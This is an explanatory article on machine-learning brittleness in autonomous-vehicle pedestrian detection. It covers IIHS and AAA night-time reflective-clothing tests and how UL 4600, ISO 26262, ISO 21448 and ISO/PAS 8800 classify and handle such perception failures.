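# Machine-Learning Brittleness as a Required Fault Category in Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Standards

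## What brittleness is and why the older fault categories miss it

Machine-learning brittleness is the tendency of a trained model to give a badly wrong output after a small or unforeseen change in its input. Its opposite is robustness, which means the output stays acceptable across a stated range of input changes. The distinction matters most where a wrong output can injure somebody, as with self-driving cars, which rely on trained models to recognise pedestrians, vehicles and obstacles.

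The best-known demonstrations of brittleness come from the laboratory. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reproduces a photograph of a school bus that AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, labels correctly. After researchers add a faint pattern of noise, AlexNet labels the bus an ostrich, although a person cannot tell the two pictures apart. On the road, odd clothing, glare or an unfamiliar vehicle can cause similar errors without an attacker.

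Safety engineers work from lists of things that can go wrong. UL 4600, the American safety standard for autonomous products, lists brittleness alongside software defects and hardware failures, but the older ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of car electronics and software, does not include it.

### From sensors to brakes

A self-driving car repeats a chain of steps many times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) record the surroundings. Perception software turns the recordings into a list of objects, such as a pedestrian 30 m ahead walking left. Prediction software estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, planning software chooses a path and a speed, and control software converts the choice into steering and braking commands. A mistake in one step can affect the steps after it, so if perception software leaves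 a pedestrian off the list, the planning software cannot brake for that pedestrian.

Autonomous vehicles use trained models mainly in perception. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, diagrammed the processing chain in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), his slides for a NASA workshop. He assigned traditional software validation to the vehicle interface and run-time safety checks to the planning algorithms, but he put three question marks beside the machine-learning stage, where the validation method would go. Planning can also use learning, or a single network can replace the whole chain and turn camera images directly into steering commands.

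No car on sale drives itself everywhere. An automated driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which its developer designed it to drive. *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, Czarnecki's slides from the University of Waterloo, lists time of day, road type, area, traffic and weather as the usual dimensions. For example, one system may handle only stop-and-go traffic, and a shuttle may run only on a few fenced-off streets.

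### Faults, errors and failures

A fault is an abnormal condition, such as a cracked solder joint or a wrong line of code. An error is the wrong internal state or output that the fault produces. A failure is the loss of the intended function, such as when the car should brake and does not. A fault can lie dormant for years before circumstances turn it into an error, and many errors never become failures because something downstream catches them.

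Random faults occur in hardware by chance at a measurable rate. Engineers can estimate how often a memory chip fails per billion hours and add a second chip. Systematic faults are part of the design and recur whenever the same conditions do. Software faults are systematic because code does not wear out, and a second copy of the same program contains the same mistake. ISO 26262 deals with both kinds, which *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) summarises as random hardware faults and systematic software failures.

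A fault model lists the kinds of fault that an analysis assumes can happen. If a kind of fault is missing from the list, analysts will not search for it, test for it or design a defence against it. It will then also be missing from the safety case, which is the structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment.

### A pedestrian in reflective strips

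A test by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, shows what brittleness can look like on a road. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three 2023 cars at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized dummy crossing in the dark. These were ordinary cars with automatic emergency braking, but like self-driving cars, they must first detect a person. All three used cameras to do this, and two also used radar.

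The results table in IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) shows that the Honda CR-V cut its speed by 95% on average when the dummy wore white and the crosswalk was lit at 10 lux. The Honda did not slow at all when the dummy wore black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints, a pattern that helps human drivers recognise a walking person. The Mazda CX-5 cut its speed by 84% for plain black clothing under 20 lux but did not slow for the strips under any lighting. The Subaru Forester stopped in every run except one, in which the dummy wore the strips.

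The test does not prove what went wrong inside the cars. Kidd and Spivey offer two explanations, inadequate sensing hardware or detection algorithms "too brittle to cope with variations in the appearance of pedestrians", and suggest that the strips on black cloth may have looked like separate segments rather than a whole person. The Honda and the Mazda also did badly overall, hitting the dummy in 84% and 88% of runs, so some of their failures reflect generally poor performance at night. But under the same light, a change of outfit that makes a pedestrian more obvious to a human driver took two of the cars from substantial braking to none.

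People mistake brittleness for a coding bug, a broken sensor or a generally poor model, and each mistake leads to the wrong repair.

Koopman's team at Carnegie Mellon fed exceptional values to robots and found many coding bugs, including arrays too small for their data, programs that accepted stale messages, and a robot arm that windmilled when given a joint angle of "infinity". A programmer can fix a bug like this by finding the line that let the value through and adding a check. When a detector misses a pedestrian in reflective strips, there is no faulty line to find, because the code that runs the network does what its programmers intended.

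A broken sensor delivers a bad signal, but technicians can rule out that fault. For *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), the American Automobile Association tested four newer cars, all free of warning lights, and had dealers calibrate the sensors wherever the manufacturer called for it. The pedestrian target wore the fluorescent, reflective clothing that American road workers wear, which is more realistic than strips on black clothing. The clothing did no harm by day, but at night its effect ranged from better avoidance in some cars to complete loss of detection in others, although nothing was broken. Sensor faults and brittleness can also occur together. Koopman showed experiments in which blur and haze degraded a network's detections. Dirt on a lens is a sensor fault, but if a detector loses a pedestrian whom a person could still make out through the smear,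 the detector is also brittle.

Poor average performance is the easiest of the three to mistake for brittleness, because both appear in test results as wrong answers. But average performance can improve while a model keeps failing under the same conditions. In AAA's tests, the cars avoided the ordinarily dressed target in 60% of night-time runs, up from none in 2019, yet the clothing could still keep a system from detecting it. A brittle model may have an excellent average score because its errors cluster in particular conditions, which the score does not identify.

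### Why the software rules do not fit

A trained model runs as software, so its mistakes would normally be classed as systematic faults and handled under the software rules of ISO 26262. Those rules follow the V model. On the left side of the V, engineers refine safety requirements into a design and the design into code. On the right side, they test each level against the document that defined it. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) examined how this scheme applies to fully autonomous cars. They discuss inductive learning, in which an algorithm generalises from examples instead of following written rules. In the accompanying slides, they observe that the requirements and high-level design are then implicit in the training data. Engineers therefore have no document for those levels to test the model against.

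Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki's *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) works through the consequences clause by clause. A specification is valuable because it covers cases nobody has tried. For example, "brake for any pedestrian in the lane" applies to an unlimited number of pedestrians. A training set covers only its own examples, so it is necessarily incomplete. Nobody can guarantee that it represents the road, and it tends to under-represent dangerous situations because they are rare. Training does not verify the model either, since it fits the model to those same examples.

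The missing specification is hard to write. Salay and Czarnecki tried to write one for "pedestrian" in a longer follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018). An upright object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected, is almost certainly a pedestrian, but that rule leaves out a person in a wheelchair. It also relies on recognizing legs and arms, and a leg is as hard to define in pixels as a person. Anything 8 feet tall or more is almost certainly not a pedestrian, but neither are most things under 8 feet. Developers train detectors because they cannot write a complete rule. Salay and Czarnecki therefore propose partial specifications, such as the height limit, and a requirement to use ordinary programming wherever a complete specification is possible.

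Reading the implementation does not solve the problem. Reviewers of ordinary code can check line by line whether each step makes sense, but a neural network's behaviour lies in millions or billions of numerical weights, none of which means anything by itself. The National Academies report concludes that this makes it impossible to inspect a network's internals for gaps in its coverage.

The 2017 analysis sorted the 34 techniques that ISO 26262 lists for individual software units by whether they apply to a trained component. About 40% do not, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes. Others carry over directly, including fault injection, in which testers deliberately break connections or alter weights, and the rest need adapting. The techniques that carry over and have the standard's strongest recommendation apply mostly at its lower risk levels, so they are little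 help for a high-risk component such as a pedestrian detector.

The follow-up separated the two obstacles. ISO 26262 grades risk from ASIL A (lowest) to ASIL D (highest), and for each grade it marks a method as recommended or highly recommended. Salay and Czarnecki gave a method *m* at grade *a* a weight *R(m,a)* of 1 or 2 accordingly, set *C(m)* to 1 if the method still works under a given obstacle and to 0 if not, and computed

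S(a) = Σ C(m)·R(m,a) / Σ R(m,a)

before averaging over the four grades. The score is the weighted share of methods that remain usable.

| Condition | Verification methods | Testing methods |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but a readable implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but an unreadable implementation | 26% | 97% |

A neural pedestrian detector has neither a full specification nor a readable implementation. The table has no score for that combination, but a method that fails when one of these is missing will also fail when both are, so at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods can still apply. The figures rest on the authors' judgement of which methods apply, and they assume a car with conventional architecture in which only single components are trained. ISO 26262 would fit a single network that does all the driving even less well,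 since it presumes units that engineers can develop and test separately.

Tests of a neural network can meet ISO 26262's code coverage requirement and still give no assurance. The standard requires testers to measure how much of the code their tests exercise, for example whether every statement ran and every branch went both ways. In a hand-written program, an untested branch may hide unknown behaviour. A neural network is largely one long sequence of multiplications and additions, and processing a single photograph runs nearly all of it. Testers can reach close to full coverage with one picture of an empty road and learn nothing about how the network handles pedestrians. Researchers have proposed measuring which artificial neurons a test activates instead, and Salay and Czarnecki accept that this serves the same intent.

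Brittleness also does not fit the random-fault category, but for a different reason. Trained models do resemble hardware in that developers expect a small error rate and ship them anyway. ISO 26262 tolerates this for hardware, since nobody can eliminate chance breakdowns, but not for software. Salay and Czarnecki read the standard as treating every failure on a unit test as serious, at every risk grade, whereas a trained model normally fails some of its tests. But a model's errors do not occur by chance as hardware faults do. A network with fixed weights gives the same answer to the same image, and similar images tend to fail together. The Honda and the Mazda did not slow for the strips in any run, and a second computer running the same network would have missed the dummy too.

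A trained model has an error rate, like hardware, and repeats its mistakes, like software, but neither the hardware rules nor the software rules cover this combination. Salay and colleagues analysed the first edition of ISO 26262 (2011), and the second edition (2018) did not close the gap. Pavlitska et al. (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, compared standards against five limitations of neural networks, including robustness, and judged that ISO 26262 covers none of them.

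### The case that nothing is new

Salay and colleagues also make the best argument against a separate category. They grant that training creates distinctive faults in the data, the learning algorithm or the layout of the network. But they argue that such a fault can only raise the component's error rate, causing an incorrect output for some input, which is the form most software failures take. They conclude that existing methods for analysing failures apply unchanged.

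This argument is right about consequences. A planner that receives no pedestrian detection will not brake for the pedestrian, whether the cause is a typing mistake, a dead camera or a reflective jacket. But the argument doesn't address causes, and the fault model is a list of causes. The cause determines which tests might expose the problem, whether a backup will share it and what a repair involves. Salay and colleagues themselves recommend that ISO 26262 require fault-detection tools made for machine learning. Czarnecki goes further in slides that cite work from 2018, proposing failure analyses designed specifically for perception because the established ones must be adapted to deal with uncertainty.

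If a fault is an abnormal condition, brittleness is arguably not a fault, since every weight in a brittle network has the value that training gave it. The standards resolve this in different ways, and UL 4600 does so by naming brittleness explicitly.

### The running example

One car will serve for the calculations from here on. It travels at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, and its pedestrian detector processes 10 camera frames a second. From the first detection to the moment the brakes bite, 0.5 s passes, the same limit that Czarnecki uses in a sample requirement for pedestrian detection. The car then slows at 6 m/s², which is firm braking. With speed *v*, delay *t* and deceleration *b*, the stopping distance is

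d = v·t + v²/(2b) = 6.9 m + 16.1 m ≈ 23 m.

Each frame in which the detector misses the pedestrian delays the start of this sequence by a tenth of a second, during which the vehicle travels 1.4 m.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 30 m ahead of the car, a distance it covers in about 21 frames without braking. If the detector sees the pedestrian at once, the car can stop with 7 m to spare, or five frames of travel. If the detector misses ten frames in a row, the car is still doing about 33 km/h when it reaches the pedestrian. If it misses 17, the car reaches the pedestrian before the brakes begin to act.

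Two detectors might each miss 1% of pedestrian frames. The first occasionally misses a single frame, and the car loses 1.4 m each time. The second misses only the one pedestrian in a hundred who wears a particular kind of jacket. It misses that person in all 21 frames, and the car hits them at 50 km/h.

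## What the standards require

A developer could truthfully report the same 1% miss rate for both detectors in the running example, even though one of them misses every pedestrian who steps out in the jacket. Whether anyone has to look for that kind of failure depends on the safety standard in use. UL 4600 requires it through long lists of topics that a safety case must address. The ISO standards divide the work among several documents, and the one that covers this case deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction.

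### How UL 4600 works

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a non-profit American standards body, published UL 4600 on 1 April 2020. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, the project grew out of a UL event in April 2018, a month after a prototype Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Mike Wagner, chief executive of the safety firm Edge Case Research, gave a talk there on self-driving development, and a UL manager then approached him about writing a standard. Koopman, the firm's chief technology officer, led the technical work. The 31 experts who voted on the text came from an insurer, a consumer group, universities, the US Department of Transportation and developers such as Uber and Aurora.

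UL 4600 does not prescribe sensors or algorithms. "We're standardizing the safety case," Koopman told the magazine. Developers can design the vehicle as they like, but they must explain why it is safe in a form that the standard controls. UL announced in 2020 that the standard sets no pass/fail criteria for performance and no acceptable level of risk, so developers must choose and defend their own miss rate for a pedestrian detector.

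Koopman and Widen (2024) explain in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that under UL 4600, an item is safe if its risk after mitigation is acceptable, and the safety case determines what is acceptable. They observe that this gives the people who write the safety case latitude over the meaning of "safe", along with the burden of showing that they have reached the goal they chose. "Item" is the standard's word for the whole product, which can include things outside the vehicle, such as a route planner running in the cloud. Risk combines the probability and severity of a loss, and losses include property damage and harm to animals as well as human injury.

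Each clause in the body of the document states a requirement, followed by a list of prompt elements, which are specific topics to consider when meeting that requirement. Each prompt element is graded mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. Koopman describes the whole as a list of "Did you think of that?" questions, ranging from lightning striking a moving car to detecting black tyre treads on a freshly paved black road.

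Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) report in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* that clause 8.4.1 in the public voting version of December 2019 requires the developer to claim that perception performs acceptably. The evidence must include at least the false negative rate (how often the system misses real objects) and the false positive rate (how often it detects objects that aren't there). The developer may add "other relevant metrics".

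Those two compulsory numbers cannot distinguish the detectors in the running example, since both detectors have a false negative rate of 1% per frame. A table of miss rates by type of clothing would distinguish them, as would the longest unbroken run of missed frames, but both are optional metrics. A developer could therefore satisfy clause 8.4.1 with the minimum evidence and overlook the jacket, so the duty to find it has to come from elsewhere in the standard.

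### Setting an item aside

The scope statement that UL (2023) issued with the third edition sets the general rule that developers must consider every prompt element and argue that the risk is acceptable despite it. The vehicle does not have to provide full service in every listed situation, and a developer may write an ODD that excludes a troublesome one. But the developer must then argue that the exclusion does not itself cause unacceptable risk.

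UL gives two worked examples. In one, a developer excludes unpaved roads without lane markings. The developer argues that maps and geofencing will keep the vehicle off them, but the safety case must also cover a paved road that is still open to traffic after a repair crew has removed its markings overnight. In the other, the developer excludes snow. Forecasts can be wrong, so the safety case must still cover snow that starts during a trip. The developer argues that the vehicle can stop safely in its lane, and presents evidence that snow is rare enough at that location for the added risk of such stops to be acceptable.

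Koopman has complained that people see how thick the document is and assume they must do everything in it, when "you only have to do the stuff that matters". His view fits the scope statement if developers can "consider" a topic by briefly arguing that it does not matter for their vehicle. For example, the developer of a shuttle confined to a warehouse yard may need to write only a sentence about tyre treads on freshly paved roads.

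A developer can keep a car off gravel roads or call it in before a snowstorm, but has no comparable control over what pedestrians wear. The operational design domain could exclude night driving or roads where people walk, but either restriction would remove much of the service. Without such a restriction, the developer has to deal with variation in clothing or argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

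UL 4600 also assumes operation without human supervision, and its scope excludes any credit for a person who drives or monitors the vehicle. On a real road, an attentive driver might have braked when the Honda in the IIHS tests did not, but a developer cannot count on that driver in the safety case.

UL describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and its lists of prompts as non-exhaustive. It expects design teams to add whatever else is relevant to their product and its ODD. For example, a team that knows workers in reflective strips are at a large rail depot in its service area every evening should add those workers to its list, even if UL's lists omit them.

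### Where learned components enter

Section 6 of UL 4600 contains the requirements on faults, hazards and risks. According to Hoss and colleagues' description of the voting version, sections 8.3 to 8.5 cover sensing, perception and machine learning in detail. UL's scope statement and edition notices do not reproduce the fault lists in section 6, so readers who need the wording or grade of a particular entry should check the standard itself. UL (2019) approved the voting version for public release, and readers can browse the third edition online for free.

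The scope statement gives several causes of brittleness the same status as conventional faults, though it does not use the word "brittleness". Item (e) covers defects and failures of hardware and software, including those in data collection, engineering tools and supporting infrastructure. Item (c) covers the effects of inaccurate, incomplete or biased data, explicitly including machine-learning training data. Item (b) covers misleading sensor data, and item (d) covers imprecise or incomplete simulation models.

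For the pedestrian detector, item (c) applies if the training set held too few people in reflective strips. Item (d) applies if the developer filled that gap with simulated jackets that reflect light differently from real ones. A labelling tool that silently dropped the boxes around people photographed at night would be a tool defect under item (e). Item (g), on the product's life cycle, covers changes in the kinds of object on the road, so the developer also has to consider jacket styles that become popular after release.

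These items concern the sources of a bad output more than the output itself, which leaves a gap. A model can be brittle even when every training image is accurate and every tool works, because no finite set of images covers every road situation. "Incomplete" data can be read to include this, since all training data are incomplete in that sense. But an analyst who reads the item narrowly might check the data against a plan, find nothing missing and move on. Listing brittleness as a separate fault prevents that reading.

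Section 6 also includes a prompt element that bears on brittleness without mentioning it. Koopman and Widen cite element 6.1.1.3.a, which highly recommends adding up the risk of the whole item. They contrast it with ordinary car-industry practice, in which engineers identify hazards, reduce the risk of each one until it is no longer unreasonable and then regard the system as safe. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require anyone to add the remainders together. If hazard *i* has probability *pᵢ* and severity *sᵢ*, the total is

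R = Σ pᵢ·sᵢ

and this can be large although every term is small.

Brittle detectors are likely to produce many small risks. Suppose a detector has 50 separate weaknesses, such as reflective strips at night or a person carrying a ladder, and each leads to one collision per 100 million km. If the developer tolerates any weakness that causes less than one collision per 50 million km, all 50 pass, but together they cause one collision every 2 million km. An analyst who grouped them under a single hazard, "fails to brake for a pedestrian", would catch the problem even without the UL element, but one who assessed each triggering condition as it turned up and then considered it resolved could miss it.

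### The editions since 2020

UL published the second edition of UL 4600 on 15 March 2022. The catalogue entry for UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) lists revised requirements for faults, hazards and risks in section 6, and changes to the safety case, assessment, sensors and object tracking. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published*, the risk assessment revisions also covered hazard logs, the running records that developers keep of known hazards.

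Koopman (2022), who wrote *The UL 4600 Guidebook*, described the changes when the edition came out. Seven task groups drafted them, including one on faults, hazards and risks. The changes he called substantive concerned the assessment process, the safety-case text and the wording of definitions. Most of the others were clarifications or added detail, and he wrote that the vast majority did not alter the standard's nature or general requirements. By his account, section 6 kept its basic approach, but individual clauses may have been renumbered or reworded, so a safety case that quotes the 2019 voting version needs checking against the current text.

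The third edition followed on 17 March 2023 and added autonomous trucks. It did this largely through trucking examples, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). UL had begun a truck standard, UL 4600-2, but the panel decided that trucks and cars did not differ enough to need separate standards.

In mid-2026, the American National Standards Institute's catalogue still listed the third edition of UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) as the most recent, although UL had expected in 2020 to update the standard about once a year. The current text is older than the first ISO document written specifically for AI in road vehicles, which came out in December 2024.

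### ISO 26262 and malfunctions

ISO 26262 and UL 4600 start from different ideas of what can cause harm. According to Koopman and Widen, ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and harm as injury to people. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, which it defines as "failure or unintended behavior of an item with respect to its design intent".

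The last phrase restricts everything above it. If a system does what its designers intended, there is no malfunction and so no hazard in the standard's sense. Koopman and Widen point out the implicit assumption that a system that perfectly implements its design intent will be safe. In one of their cases, a manufacturer programmed a driving automation system to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. The software worked as designed, but the rolling stops led to a recall in the United States.

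It is less clear whether ISO 26262 covers a failure to detect a pedestrian in a jacket. The failure could count as "unintended behaviour", since the designers intended the car to detect pedestrians. But that reading requires a statement of design intent precise enough to distinguish a malfunction from an accepted limit, such as not seeing a pedestrian hidden behind a van. For a trained detector, that statement would be part of the specification that developers cannot write in full.

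ISO 26262's risk grades, called ASILs, also depend partly on the driver. The standard derives a hazard's ASIL from its severity, how often people are exposed to it, and its controllability, meaning how easily the people involved can avoid the harm. Controllability is a reasonable factor when a driver can brake, but Koopman and Widen call it potentially problematic for vehicles with nobody on board. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes strengthening controllability with two more properties, transferability and predictability. It also cites the gaps that Salay and Czarnecki found as its reason to require rules for rejecting inputs unlike the training data.

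### ISO 21448 and functional insufficiencies

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns accidents in which every part works as built. In the introduction, ISO (2022) states that acceptable safety requires the absence of unreasonable risk from every hazard, including hazards due to failures and hazards due to insufficiencies of specification or performance. ISO 26262 deals with the failures, and ISO 21448 adds the insufficiencies.

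The standard keeps ISO 26262's definitions of safety and risk but drops "malfunctioning" from the definition of a hazard, which is now a potential source of harm caused by hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. A functional insufficiency is either an insufficiency of specification, where the requirements are incomplete, or a performance insufficiency, where the technology is not capable enough. Either can remain inactive until a triggering condition activates it.

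These terms fit the jacket case well, and applying them doesn't require deciding whether the network is "broken". The detector's inability to recognise a person wearing reflective strips is a performance insufficiency, and the strips at night are the triggering condition. If the developer's requirements never mentioned reflective clothing, there is also an insufficiency of specification.

However, the category also includes problems unrelated to brittleness. Koopman and Widen illustrate technical limitations with radar pulses that produce no return, sensors of finite range and objects hidden from view. In those cases the information never reaches the software, whereas a brittle detector can miss a pedestrian whom a person would see in the same image. The two problems call for different remedies, because a better sensor helps when the signal is missing, but a brittle detector may fail even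 on a perfect image. ISO 21448 places both under one heading, so the analyst has to distinguish them.

ISO 21448 requires developers to look for triggering conditions. Clause 7 of its 2019 predecessor, ISO/PAS 21448, quoted by Hoss and colleagues, states that events that can trigger potentially hazardous behaviour "shall be identified" and their effect on safety assessed. That document covered driver assistance only up to SAE Level 2, at which a human drives with help from the system, and stated that it was probably not sufficient for higher levels. The 2022 standard also covers the driving behaviour of autonomous vehicles.

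The method is to shrink the set of scenarios that are both hazardous and unknown. For example, an encounter with a person in a reflective jacket belongs to that set until a track test reveals the hazard. A successful repair then makes the scenario no longer hazardous. The developer continues until no unreasonable risk remains.

Koopman and Widen see a weakness in ISO 21448, which accepts that specifications start out incomplete but presumes that developers can make them complete enough before deployment. Public roads keep producing new situations, and some of the cases they cite are strange. One robotaxi drove through a construction zone into wet concrete, and others dragged downed power lines along a street. The ODD raises a related problem. A manufacturer can rely on a human driver to avoid conditions that the car cannot handle, but a driverless vehicle must itself recognise that it has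 left its ODD and respond safely, which depends on the same perception software that may be failing.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and general functional safety

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles: Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a provisional document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026. UL Solutions, which sells testing and training in this field, says the specification covers undesired vehicle behaviour due to output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements.

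ISO/PAS 8800 thus covers errors caused by brittleness and the two older kinds of error in one document, but handles them separately. UL Solutions explains that developers address malfunctions of AI systems by tailoring clauses from parts 4, 6 and 8 of ISO 26262. For functional insufficiencies, they use an extension of ISO 21448, with a cause-and-effect chain for finding root causes. The table applies this division to five ways the car in the running example could miss the same pedestrian.

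| Why the car misses the pedestrian | Type of problem | Where the method comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A memory fault changes one of the network's weights | Random hardware error | ISO 26262, tailored |
| Code before the network swaps two colour channels | Systematic error | ISO 26262, tailored |
| The network does not recognise a person in reflective strips | Output insufficiency, through a performance insufficiency | ISO 21448, extended |
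| Nobody specified that a kneeling road worker counts as a pedestrian | Output insufficiency, through an insufficiency of specification | ISO 21448, extended |
| A parked van hides the pedestrian from the camera | Performance insufficiency of the sensing system | ISO 21448 |

An engineer who sees only that an object is missing cannot tell which row applies and has to find the cause before choosing a method.

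Functional safety standards outside the car industry have been slower to cover machine-learning components. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) examined how these standards apply to machines such as autonomous mobile robots. The standards assign a function a Safety Integrity Level (SIL), the general counterpart of the automotive ASIL, and the SIL determines which measures engineers must take against software faults. The standards do not consider machine learning for safety-relevant behaviour, so they include no measures for it.

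The paper proposes replacing the fixed link between a grade and its measures with an assurance case, in which developers argue that the measures they chose are sufficient for their system. The idea was presented to a workshop of specialists from industry, German accident insurers and standards committees. It is close to UL 4600's approach and has the same drawback. An assurance case can fit a new technology, but it is easier to dispute than a fixed list and harder to check, because judging it takes a capable reader.

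ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, addresses AI in functional safety across industries. It provides information and sets no requirements, so nobody can conform to it as they would to ISO 26262. Its contents list includes a section on resilience to "adversarial and intentional malicious inputs", with general mitigations and a subsection on attacks against AI models (ISO/IEC, 2024). Such inputs are the laboratory form of brittleness, like the doctored photograph of the school bus. Brittleness can also occur without malicious intent, as with the pedestrian in reflective strips, but an analyst who works only from the adversarial heading may treat it as a security problem.

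### Whether "fault" is the right word

Engineers normally use "fault" for something abnormal, so calling brittleness a fault stretches the word. ISO uses "insufficiency" instead, but the two concepts are similar. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) applies the usual chain of fault, error and failure to trained networks, with an insufficiency in the model taking the place of the fault. Certain inputs, called triggering conditions, expose the insufficiency and produce a wrong output, which is the error. If software after the model does not catch the error, the result can be a failure that matters for safety.

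On this account, the dispute is largely over a label, since the structure of the analysis stays the same. But people use the label to decide who handles a problem and with which tools.

Classifying brittleness as a fault brings it into work that safety engineers already do, without a separate process. They list faults, inject them to see what happens, design ways to detect them at run time and check whether a backup would share them. It is also harder to leave a fault on the list without a response than to excuse an insufficiency as a known limit of the technology. Koopman and Widen recount that after a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian it had struck, the company tried to present the event as a freak accident that could not have been foreseen. The car had lost track of the person beneath it and then pulled over.

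A company may also have separate teams for functional safety and SOTIF. The functional safety team can reasonably say that the network ran as designed, and the SOTIF team can reasonably say that a wrong software output is a software matter. If both teams list brittleness, they are less likely to overlook it.

Calling brittleness a "fault" also has drawbacks, because the word suggests a defect in one place that somebody can find and remove. Developers cannot remove brittleness in that way, since retraining on reflective jackets changes the whole network and may disturb its response to something else. Telling developers to remove the fault is also poor guidance when safety goals conflict. A detector tuned to miss fewer pedestrians, for example, will usually report more objects that aren't there, and a car that brakes hard for one of them may be hit from behind. *A causal model of safety assurance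 for machine learning* suggests treating assurance as an optimisation problem, because a model may have to meet several safety goals whose acceptance criteria conflict.

Existing fault rules can also mislead engineers who apply them unchanged to trained models. An engineer who treats brittleness as a random fault might take two cameras that each miss a pedestrian 1% of the time and multiply the rates to get 0.01%. If both cameras feed the same network and the pedestrian's jacket causes the misses, both will miss together and the true rate will stay near 1%. The ordinary software rules are too strict for trained models, which normally fail some of their tests.

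Some accidents are hard to classify as model brittleness. In one case described by Koopman and Widen, a robotaxi hit the rear of an articulated bus. The sensors had detected the back half of the bus, but the tracking software was following the front half and ignored the back. By their account, nothing had broken and no network had overlooked the bus, but the design had no way to handle a vehicle that bends. ISO 21448 would readily class this as a functional insufficiency, whereas a fault model that covers hardware faults, software bugs and brittleness might have no obvious category for it.

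The practical case for listing brittleness as a fault is good, provided that the entry has its own methods rather than those for chips or code. A developer who follows the ISO documents can do the same work under "performance insufficiency", but should still record brittleness by name in the list of insufficiencies, because the broad heading could hide the specific problem.

### Who has to comply

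UL 4600 is a voluntary industry standard. Its scope statement leaves governments to decide regulations, liability, and how much risk society should accept. Federal officials sat on the voting panel, but that did not give the standard the force of law. It can become binding indirectly, since UL intends that standards for particular end products may refer to it or require it, and a customer or insurer could write it into a contract.

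UL 4600 does not make the ISO standards compulsory. Koopman's unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* describes it as an umbrella under which most teams will use ISO 26262 or the American military standard MIL-STD-882. A team may use another method if it addresses the same issues. The developer needs an independent assessment, but the assessor may work for the same company, and the developer need not publish the safety case or announce the result.

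Koopman and Widen describe two ways the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road-safety regulator, enforces safety. It can act against a vehicle that fails the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which are specific tests aimed mainly at conventional features. It can also investigate a safety defect and require a recall. A defect here can be a behaviour, a design flaw or another issue that the agency associates with a pattern of losses.

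In a defect investigation, NHTSA does not need to show that a detector is brittle, or that brittleness is a fault, if cars keep hitting the same kind of pedestrian. Koopman and Widen give the example of a driving automation system that repeatedly hit emergency vehicles, with at least 14 crashes, 15 injuries and one death. The eventual recall addressed a pattern of crashes rather than a single reproducible defect. The common theme was inadequate limits on where the system could operate and inadequate enforcement of driver attention. Koopman and Widen add that NHTSA's decisions have not historically considered whether a vehicle is safer than human drivers overall. A good average safety record would therefore not necessarily protect a developer whose cars fail to detect people wearing one kind of jacket.

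A safety case is supposed to exist before the car goes on the road, but a pattern of failures appears only after people have been hurt. Hoss and colleagues describe the federal guidance *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* as a "nonregulatory approach" under which manufacturers follow and document their own safety processes. The element closest to brittleness is object and event detection and response, the ability to detect and respond to any circumstance relevant to the driving task. The guidance leaves it to manufacturers to show that their vehicles have this ability.

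The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping applies to SAE Level 3 highway systems, which drive by themselves but may hand control back to a person. According to Hoss and colleagues, the manufacturer must show an independent technical service that the system complies. Perception must cover a minimum field of view, and the system must detect conditions that reduce its range. The prescribed scenarios include small targets, such as pedestrians and motorcycles, near the edges of that field. The technical service chooses the exact parameters, which makes it harder to prepare a car for one known test. Collision-avoidance tests also account for lighting, weather and road conditions. These requirements do check perception, but a car could meet them and still fail to detect a pedestrian in unusual clothing if the test dummies wore ordinary coats.

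Developers view the voluntary standards differently. In *FOSDEM talk by Paul Sherwood*, a message to a mailing list for system-safety engineers, Koopman (2025) wrote that some autonomous-vehicle companies, though not all, had publicly dismissed safety standards as useless. He wrote that working engineers tended to see the standards' value in private but were in a hurry, and that senior executives did not want to be accountable for compliance. He understood that the same attitude extended to simpler microcontroller software, for which ISO 26262 is clearly suitable. Koopman wrote much of UL 4600 and is not a neutral observer, but the difficulty of specifying a neural network does not explain a refusal to apply ISO 26262 to conventional code.

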